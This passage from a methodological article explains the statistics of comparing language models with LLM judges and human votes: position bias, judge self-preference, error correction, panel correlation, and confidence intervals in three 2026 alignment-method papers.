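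The score can therefore stay stable while individual verdicts change. In a separate test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.2 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Someone comparing two models could ignore those changes, but they would matter if the verdicts were used as training data. Yorke chose two closely matched models, and verdicts would probably change less often if one model were much better.

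### Ties that come from swapping the answers

Both studies showed each pair of answers in both orders because LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Cai and colleagues represent this position bias by adding a term *b* to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \begin{cases} s_A - s_B + b & \text{if A comes first} \\ s_A - s_B - b & \text{if B comes first} \end{cases}$$

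Suppose that A should win 54.1% of the time, as in the running example, and *b* is 0.5. A then wins 66% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 42% when it comes second. Showing both orders equally often gives an average of 53.8%, close to 54.1%. Always showing A first would increase its lead from 28 Elo points to 115.

When the judge picks A in one order and B in the other, researchers usually record a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did on MT-Bench. Han and Kim also recorded a tie when the judge called one in only one of the two orders. Under this rule, between 11.6% (Opus) and 22.1% (Luna) of the verdicts were ties, even though the voters had picked a winner every time. The published figures imply that the judges called a tie in both orders on only about 0.5% to 1% of comparisons, so more than 90% of the recorded ties came from verdicts that changed between the two orders.

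A tie recorded because an LLM judge contradicted itself differs from a tie called by a human rater. Suppose a judge produces the totals in the running example by picking A in both orders 400 times, picking B in both orders 340 times, and contradicting itself 260 times. A person who called 260 ties would have seen little difference between the answers or not looked closely. In its 260 ties, the judge named a winner in each order, but its choice changed when the answers were swapped.

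A judge with less position bias would give consistent verdicts on some of those 260 pairs, so the tie rate would fall even though the answers were the same. A's lead would then probably grow under the half-win rule. If an analyst fitted the Rao-Kupper formula to these verdicts, the formula's threshold for noticing a difference would partly measure the judge's position bias.

Contradictions can also come from random variation. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half of all pairs without favouring either position. Repeating the test helps to separate chance from the effect of answer order. Han and Kim ran 500 comparisons three times in both orders, and Flash-Lite's combined verdicts were identical every time. Its ties must therefore come from the order of the answers. Luna's combined verdicts were identical on only 81% of the comparisons, so chance probably explains some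 of its ties.

Cai and colleagues avoid these artificial ties by analysing the verdict from each order separately and estimating *b* for each judge. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. In one test with five order-sensitive judges, they showed nearly all pairs in a single order. Scores calculated without accounting for order then became much less accurate at predicting human votes, while scores from the formula with *b* stayed about as accurate. The formula doesn't account for genuine ties, which they leave for future work.

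### Judges that favour particular models

Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a judge's preference for a particular model. Han and Kim measured how much more often each judge favoured a provider's models than the voters did. On this measure, Opus favoured Anthropic's models over other providers' by 17 percentage points and Sonnet by 13, while Haiku disfavoured them by 14. Flash-Lite favoured Google's models by 19 points. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but favoured Anthropic's by 25 points more than the voters did. Since the voters ranked the three Claude models last, Luna's preference for them probably explains much of its unusual ranking.

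In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, Arena (2026) reports that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Han and Kim write that twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026, and that most of the judges also favoured closely related models.

Some self-preference may be justified, because a strong model's answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that more capable ones often had a larger self-preference. Researchers may also overestimate self-preference, because a model that gets a question wrong may be bad at judging any answer to it, including other models' answers. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Are LLM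 Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained significant.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Two numbers describe how a judge's errors affect a win rate. Its sensitivity is the share of comparisons won by A according to people that the judge also gives to A. Its specificity is the same share for B. Suppose that people prefer A in 60% of decisive comparisons, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75. The judge will then give A

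$$0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.58,$$

or 58% of the comparisons. The first term is the wins it recognises, and the second is B's wins that it wrongly gives to A. More prompts bring the judged win rate closer to 58%, not to 60%:

| Prompts | 95% interval around a judged 58% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.9–61.1% |
| 10,000 | 57.0–59.0% |
| 100,000 | 57.7–58.3% |

Only the widest interval contains the true value. An error of two points hardly matters here because A is ahead either way, but the same judge can pick the wrong winner when the models are close. If people preferred A only 48% of the time, the judge would prefer it 51.4% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the interval would run from 50.4% to 52.4%, and the study would report a significant win for A, the worse model.

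This happens because the judge labels A's wins correctly more often than B's. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.775, its errors would pull every win rate towards 50% but would not change the expected winner, so self-preference is a bigger problem than random mistakes.

Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons for each pair of models and checked whether at least 95% of the samples favoured the same model as the full set of human votes. For two cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of 23 pairs, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs. These two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Luna didn't meet the standard on 16 pairs at any sample size, and more verdicts wouldn't have fixed its bias.

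### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know the judge's sensitivity *q*<sub>1</sub> and specificity *q*<sub>0</sub>, they can work backwards from the judged win rate *p* to the win rate θ that people would give. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

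$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.58 + 0.75 - 1}{0.75 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.33}{0.55} = 0.60$$

To estimate the two error rates, people have to vote on some comparisons that the judge has also seen, known as the calibration set. The estimates are uncertain, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies any error in them. The variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

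where *n* is the number of comparisons that only the judge decides, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of calibration comparisons that people gave to A and B. The first term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from calibration. Suppose that the judge decides 1,000 comparisons and the calibration set has 100 wins for each model:

| What the interval includes | 95% interval |
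|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 54.4–65.6% |
| Sampling and calibration error | 48.1–71.9% |
| Calibration error only (unlimited judged comparisons) | 49.5–70.5% |

A's lead looks significant if the researchers treat the judge's error rates as exact, but not if they include the calibration error. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge wouldn't make the lead significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human votes. Lee and colleagues' full method also makes small-sample adjustments, which barely change these figures.

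The researchers tested their intervals on human votes from Chatbot Arena for six early models, including GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. Each model faced randomly chosen opponents, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes for calibration and estimated the win rate on the other 90%. The nominal 95% intervals covered the human win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they would rarely separate models of similar strength.

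The human votes may be more useful without the judge. If people had voted on 200 randomly chosen comparisons between A and B and preferred A in 60% of them, the interval would run from 53.2% to 66.8%, which is narrower than the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough on Arena to improve on using the human votes alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85%, even when the models are evenly matched, which is the most favorable case for a judge. GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge helps depends on the task.

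A lab can calibrate a judge once and reuse the correction for later models, even if they win more or less often than the old one, as long as the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate. The provider preferences in Han and Kim's study suggest that these rates can change between models, so an error rate measured on Gemini's answers may not apply to Claude's.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

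A panel of judges can cancel out individual biases without human votes only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine judges from seven model families overlapped. The design effect for several raters on one prompt also applies to these judges, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors. On 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that specifies which answer is better, this correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3.

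The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Kohli could identify the best judge only because the correct answers were available. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges also did worse than two single judges. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.89 for both Haiku and Flash-Lite.

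Kohli also had the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. They all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People disagree about many of these items too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

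Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. On the main set, the average error correlation was only 0.05 higher within model families than between them, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped either.

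A panel's verdicts on the same prompt can narrow a study's interval even less than these figures suggest, because the calculation counts only shared errors, and judges also agree when they are right.

Agreement among judges is also weak evidence of what people prefer. In Arena's analysis, when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In Han and Kim's data, the three cheaper judges all picked a winner on 2,351 comparisons and all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of them, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements with the voter had been independent. But each comparison had only one voter, and a voter with unusual taste would make every judge seem wrong. When results were totaled for each pair of models, which averages out individual tastes, the three judges shared only one wrong result in 23. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human votes to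 find out which judge suits the task, since you can't tell from how often the judges agree with each other.

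## Three papers that say one alignment method beats another

Papers that introduce an alignment method usually include a table in which it beats the alternatives, but few give the uncertainty in that result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Three papers from 2026 give confidence intervals but draw stronger conclusions than the intervals support.

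*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) presents COALA, which freezes a language model and trains a small neural network on top of it. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) uses language models to turn 20 preference pairs into written instructions, so the model itself needs no training. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* starts from DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and favours the better ones. The paper adds a thinking checklist reward (TCR) for reasoning that covers the points on a checklist.

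| | COALA | Spec learning | DAPO with TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rivals | DPO, ORPO, supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DAPO, DPO |
| Voters | 107 people | GLM-5.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Questions | 25 for each of two tasks | Up to 100 for each of seven datasets | 480 for each of five base models |
| Ties | No tie option | No tie option; unreadable verdicts dropped | Allowed; the measure is the win difference |
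| Intervals | Wald, for each method's share | Wilson, for each win rate | Bootstrap, for three benchmarks pooled |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and ORPO combines this with preference training in one step.

### COALA and the runner-up

Participants in the COALA survey saw four answers to each question, one from each method, and picked the most helpful answer to an educational question or the most positive film review.

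| Task | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational questions | 39.1% (29.9–48.3) | 28.8% (20.2–37.4) | 15.5% (8.7–22.3) | 16.6% (9.5–23.7) |
| Film reviews | 42.7% (33.3–52.1) | 24.8% (16.6–33.0) | 20.1% (12.5–27.7) | 12.4% (6.2–18.6) |

Feng and Pilanci conclude that COALA's gains on educational questions are statistically significant because its interval lies entirely above those of ORPO and supervised fine-tuning. They leave DPO, the runner-up, out of this argument, and its interval overlaps COALA's. COALA's interval, from 29.9% to 48.3%, describes only its own share, so testing it against DPO requires an interval for the difference between their shares.

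The two shares come from the same choices, and a person who picks COALA's answer can't also pick DPO's. When one share is high by chance, the other therefore tends to be low, which makes the difference less certain than it would be for two separate samples. For shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of *n* choices, the covariance is −*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>/*n*, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_1 - p_2) = \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + 2p_1p_2}{n} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}.$$

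For COALA and DPO on educational questions, with *n* = 107 as in Feng and Pilanci's own intervals, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.391 + 0.288 - 0.103^2}{107}} = 0.079.$$

COALA's lead of 10.3 points isn't significant (interval −5.2 to 25.8, p = 0.19). The lead of 17.9 points on film reviews is significant when taken on its own (interval 2.7 to 33.1).

However, 107 is the number of people, and each seems to have answered all 25 questions, making 2,675 choices per task. Using *n* = 107 would be right if each person had answered only one question, or had picked the same method every time. If all 2,675 choices were independent, the interval for COALA's lead on educational questions would run from 7.2 to 13.4 points, and the lead would be clearly significant.

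They aren't independent either, because everyone judged the same answers. COALA beat DPO by 65.4% to 29.9% on a question about what a sonata is, but lost by 39.3% to 30.8% on one about the most valuable work of art. Feng and Pilanci print results for seven of the 25 educational questions. COALA averages 53.7% on those seven, so it must average about 33% on the other 18, and the same calculation gives DPO about 31%. Most of COALA's lead therefore comes from the seven published examples.

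If the 18 other questions vary about as much as the published ones, treating the questions as a sample gives an interval of roughly 0 to 20 points for COALA's advantage over DPO. That advantage is therefore uncertain on new educational questions, though COALA's advantage over the two weaker methods is much larger.

### Wald, Wilson and paired intervals

Feng and Pilanci used Wald intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share. The standard error is calculated from that share, so if a method wins 20 of 20 comparisons, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

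A Wilson interval contains every true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true share instead. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 20 wins out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For COALA's 39.1%, it runs from 30.4% to 48.6%, almost the same as the Wald interval, so switching to Wilson wouldn't have fixed the comparison with DPO.

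A paired interval is useful when two methods answer the same prompts and a judge compares each with a third model. Suppose method A beats GPT-4 on 45 of 100 prompts and method B on 35. Treating these as separate samples gives an interval for A's lead from −3.5 to 23.5 points. But if both methods beat GPT-4 on 30 of the prompts, then only A wins on 15 and only B on 5. Putting 0.15 and 0.05 into the formula for two shares of one sample gives an interval from 1.5 to 18.5 points. The lead is now significant because the paired calculation removes variation in prompt difficulty that affects both methods.

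Arawjo ran simulations to find out which methods work with 15 to 100 items, using artificial scores and samples from real benchmarks. The evalstats software package, which accompanies the study, applies these recommendations automatically. For results with two outcomes, such as a win or a loss, they are:

| Purpose | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Interval for one win rate | Wilson |
| Interval for a difference on the same prompts | Bonett-Price, which adds one to each count of prompts that only one method won |
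| p-value for that difference | McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, with a "mid-p" adjustment that makes it less conservative |
| Intervals for several comparisons | Šidák, which widens every interval |
| p-values for several comparisons | Shaffer, or Romano-Wolf with at least 30 items |

In the example with 15 and 5 prompts, the Bonett-Price interval runs from 1.0 to 18.6 points, and the mid-p value is 0.027. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items because nearly all versions were too narrow. For paired results with two outcomes, no version reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. Arawjo also warns against testing an LLM judge's raw scores without using human labels to correct for the judge's bias.

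### Spec learning and the missing verdicts

Krishnan and colleagues report that spec learning beats DPO on all seven datasets, although DPO trained on about 1,000 preference pairs and spec learning used 20. GLM-5.1 judged each pair of answers three times, with their positions varied, and had to pick a winner each time. The majority verdict decided the result. The researchers used Wilson intervals, which suit these sample sizes. The last column below applies the product rule to the two methods' win rates against the untuned base model.

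| Dataset | Spec learning against DPO | Spec learning against base | DPO against base | Implied rate, spec learning against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 83% (74–89) | 66% | 71% | 44% |
| Code preferences | 82% (73–88) | 71% | 67% | 55% |
| Truthfulness | 80% (65–89) | 64% | 61% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 75% (66–82) | 78% | 79% | 49% |
| Code security | 73% (64–81) | 73% | 68% | 56% |
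| Psychotherapy | 71% (53–84) | 84% | 81% | 55% |
| General helpfulness | 58% (48–67) | 55% | 70% | 34% |

The interval for general helpfulness includes 50%, so at most six of the seven leads are significant. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this dataset as a weak point and say DPO keeps its advantage there because a short set of rules can't cover such varied requests. With Gemma as the judge, the same setup won only 29% of comparisons with DPO.

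The psychotherapy result is less certain than its interval suggests. GLM-5.1 gave unreadable verdicts on about 70% of the pairs, perhaps because it declined to judge sensitive conversations. The published interval matches 22 wins in 31 readable verdicts. If the other 69 verdicts are missing, spec learning's win rate over all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 22% to 91%, and it would need to win at least 29 of those 69 to lead. The Wilson interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation in the readable verdicts. Krishnan and colleagues call the result suggestive.

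The last column shows a larger problem. Spec learning and DPO beat the base model about equally often, at 70% and 71% on average, so the product rule predicts a near-draw, but the judge preferred spec learning in 75% of the direct comparisons. On Stack Exchange, the gap between the predicted 44% and the observed 83% is far too large to be sampling error. The multipliers that Bakshi and colleagues found for related models can't explain it either, because they would push the prediction further below 50%.

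Inconsistent judging may be part of the explanation. For 13% to 25% of the prompts, depending on the dataset, the judge's three pairwise verdicts formed a cycle. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would form one 25% of the time. Spec learning's direct win over DPO is evidence about GLM-5.1's verdicts on that pair, but the other comparisons don't support the claim that spec learning's answers are much better. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human votes, and a few hundred would help.

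### What pooling hides in the TCR results

*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* compares DAPO with and without TCR on three benchmarks. The table shows the win difference in favour of TCR, in percentage points:

| Base model | Vicuna (80 questions) | Dolly (200) | BPO-test (200) | Average of the three | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.25 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 0.2 to 16.0 |
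| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.25 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 1.9 to 17.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.25 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 0.6 to 16.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 10.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 7.7 | −0.6 to 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 13.75 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | −1.5 to 14.6 |

The pooled interval is above zero for three base models and includes zero for the other two, but this doesn't show that TCR works for only three of them. The largest and smallest pooled gains, about 9.6 and 6.3 points, differ by 3.3 points, which is well within sampling error.

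Pooling combines all 480 questions, so Vicuna contributes one-sixth of the result. The headline average counts the three benchmarks equally, which gives each Vicuna question 2.5 times the weight of a question from either of the others. Because TCR did especially well on Vicuna, the headline average is higher than the pooled gain for every base model. The published intervals are for the pooled gain. If they were calculated for the headline average, the interval for Qwen2.5-3B would run from −0.4 to 17.5, and only two base models would have an interval above zero.

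The pooled interval also doesn't show where the gains occurred. With Llama3.1-8B and DeepSeek-7B, TCR won only five more of the 200 Dolly questions than it lost. A pooled gain can be positive even when a method makes answers worse on one benchmark. TCR didn't do worse on any benchmark here, but none of the 15 gains in the table is individually significant.

Taken together, the five base models give stronger evidence for TCR. All 15 gains are positive, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred TCR on Vicuna with every base model. The gains are not independent, because all five models answered the same questions. Still, a modest average benefit is more plausible than no benefit.

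### Several rivals and several benchmarks

Each extra method or benchmark in a comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Feng and Pilanci compared COALA with three other methods on two tasks, which makes six comparisons. If the methods were all equally good and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

The Šidák correction keeps that chance at 5% by using a threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/6), or 0.0085, for each comparison. With *n* = 107 again, COALA's lead over DPO on film reviews has a p-value of 0.021 and a Šidák interval from −2.5 to 38.3 points, so it is no longer significant. Holm's procedure raises the threshold to 0.025 by this comparison, so the lead narrowly passes. COALA's four leads over ORPO and supervised fine-tuning pass both corrections. For spec learning, five of the seven leads easily pass a Šidák correction,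 but the psychotherapy and general helpfulness results don't.

Choosing the best version of a method after seeing its results creates a similar problem. Krishnan and colleagues tried three language models for deriving the rules from the preference pairs. The average win rate against DPO was 69% to 71% with each model. The headline figure of 75% comes from taking the best of the three results for each dataset. If all three versions were equally good, with a true win rate of 70% and independent errors, taking the best of three results on 100 prompts each would raise the expected figure to about 74%. Krishnan and colleagues disclose the choice, and every version beat DPO on every dataset. They could have avoided the inflation by choosing the version on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

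### Training the same method twice

Votes compare two trained models, while a paper's conclusion is usually about the methods that produced them. Training the same method again, with different random choices, can give a better or worse model. With *r* training runs and *n* prompts, the variance of a method's average win rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n},$$

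if every run uses new prompts. Reusing the prompts makes the second term larger than it would be with new ones, but in either case only more training runs reduce the first term.

Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and retraining changes a method's win rate against a fixed opponent with a standard deviation of 2 points. A lab trains each method once and collects 10,000 votes on each model. The difference between the two win rates then has a standard error of 0.7 points from the votes and a standard deviation of 2.8 points from training. An interval based only on the votes would show a significant difference about 63% of the time. The difference between the two trained models would usually be real, but it wouldn't show that one method is better.

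A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. In addition to their survey, Feng and Pilanci had GPT-4o compare their models with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, leaving out ties, and reported results for three runs of each method. For Mistral-7B, ORPO's standard deviation was between 2.3 and 2.9 points. COALA's was much smaller in some settings, and only 0.09 points for Llama 8B after training on educational conversations. COALA's final training step has a single best solution, which should make repeated runs similar. But Yorke's repeated runs showed that even an unchanged judge can add more than 0.09 points of variation.

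Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation. With Mistral-7B and the educational data, COALA's length-controlled win rate was 24.61% and DPO's was 24.19%. The difference of 0.42 points is smaller than its standard error of 0.71, which would be larger if it included uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

Spec learning doesn't train the model, but its results still depend on which preference pairs it receives. With Gemma as the judge, its win rate against DPO on the truthfulness dataset was 93% with 20 pairs, 27% with 30 and 75% with 40. A Wilson interval around any of these figures treats the written instructions as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from using different pairs. To measure that variation, Krishnan and colleagues would need to draw several sets of 20 pairs and write new instructions from each.

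### A reported draw between RLAIF and RLHF

Small differences are also hard to interpret when a paper reports a draw. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to train a model, while RLAIF uses preferences from another language model, which are cheaper. In a 2023 paper, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two methods on summarisation. People preferred RLAIF's summaries to those from supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and RLHF's 73% of the time. In direct comparisons between the two, each won 50% of the time.

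From the indirect results, the product rule predicts that RLAIF would win 48% of its comparisons with RLHF, close to the 50% observed when the two were compared directly. A lab choosing between the methods could reasonably prefer the cheaper one.

A 50% win rate between RLAIF and RLHF doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good. With 100 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%, and narrowing it to 47–53% would take about 1,070 votes. Researchers who want to report a draw need an equivalence test. They would also need several training runs of each method to generalize the result beyond the models compared.

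### Length-controlled win rates

RLAIF and RLHF both produced longer summaries than supervised fine-tuning, which may have helped them win. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a method would win if the two answers were equally long. Krishnan and colleagues calculated it with a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B).$$

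They set the length difference to zero, which leaves β<sub>0</sub>, and convert β<sub>0</sub> back into a win rate. If β<sub>0</sub> is 0.1 and each extra 500 characters adds 0.5 to the log-odds, method A wins 65% of comparisons when its answer is 500 characters longer and 52% when the lengths are equal.

For spec learning, the adjustment never changed which side was ahead. Krishnan and colleagues say it moved each result by at most 6 points, but DPO's win rate against the base model on the truthfulness dataset rose 9 points, from 61% to 70%.

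For COALA, controlling for length changed the order in one setting. With Llama 8B and the educational data, DPO had the higher raw win rate (38.53% to 38.20%), but COALA had the higher length-controlled rate (40.90% to 40.68%). Both differences are too small to matter in practice, and reporting only one measure would give a misleadingly clear order. TCR came first on AlpacaEval by every measure with all five base models, but with Llama3.1-8B its length-controlled rate was 16.87%, compared with 16.85% for the next-best method.

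Whether to control for length depends on the question. The adjustment removes the advantage a training method gains by teaching a model to add empty sentences, but it can remove part of a real improvement when the model learns to include a missing step in a proof and its answer gets longer. The adjusted estimate is also less reliable when one method's answers are nearly always longer, because few comparisons are between answers of equal length.

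### Removing presentation from the French votes

*What Wins a Vote* tests a broader adjustment on 137,293 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA. It adds the measured differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f$$

Here Δ<sub>f</sub> is the difference on feature *f*, and γ<sub>f</sub> is the strength of its association with winning. The full model includes formatting, length, readability, vocabulary variety and sentence structure. It uses the 127,092 votes that have all the measurements. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds.

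The adjusted and raw scores correlate at 0.931, but 36 of the 116 models move by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, falls 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rises 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard adjusts only for length and formatting. In July 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

One argument for the adjustment is that presentation can sway voters regardless of an answer's content. In the full model, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after one turn and 3.1% higher odds after several. Voters may have relied less on formatting once they had seen more of each model's work. But people chose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of conversations may also differ in other ways.

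But clear structure can be part of a good answer. Headings help a reader find information, and a varied vocabulary may reflect more specific content. Models with higher raw scores used more formatting on average (correlation 0.60), but the votes alone aren't enough to tell whether formatting wins votes or better models organise their answers better.

Comparisons with other benchmarks don't show that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, and ability is only part of what people want from a chatbot. Across 38 models, the raw French ranking correlates at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowers the correlation to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowers it to 0.635. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the adjustments may make no real difference to how well the ranking tracks ability.

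The study recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings together and proposes an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed. Researchers comparing two alignment methods could run a small version by removing bold text and headings from both methods' answers and collecting new votes. If the new method's lead disappeared, they would know it came from formatting, though they would still have to decide whether that formatting helps users. Length is harder to test this way because shortening an answer usually changes its content too.
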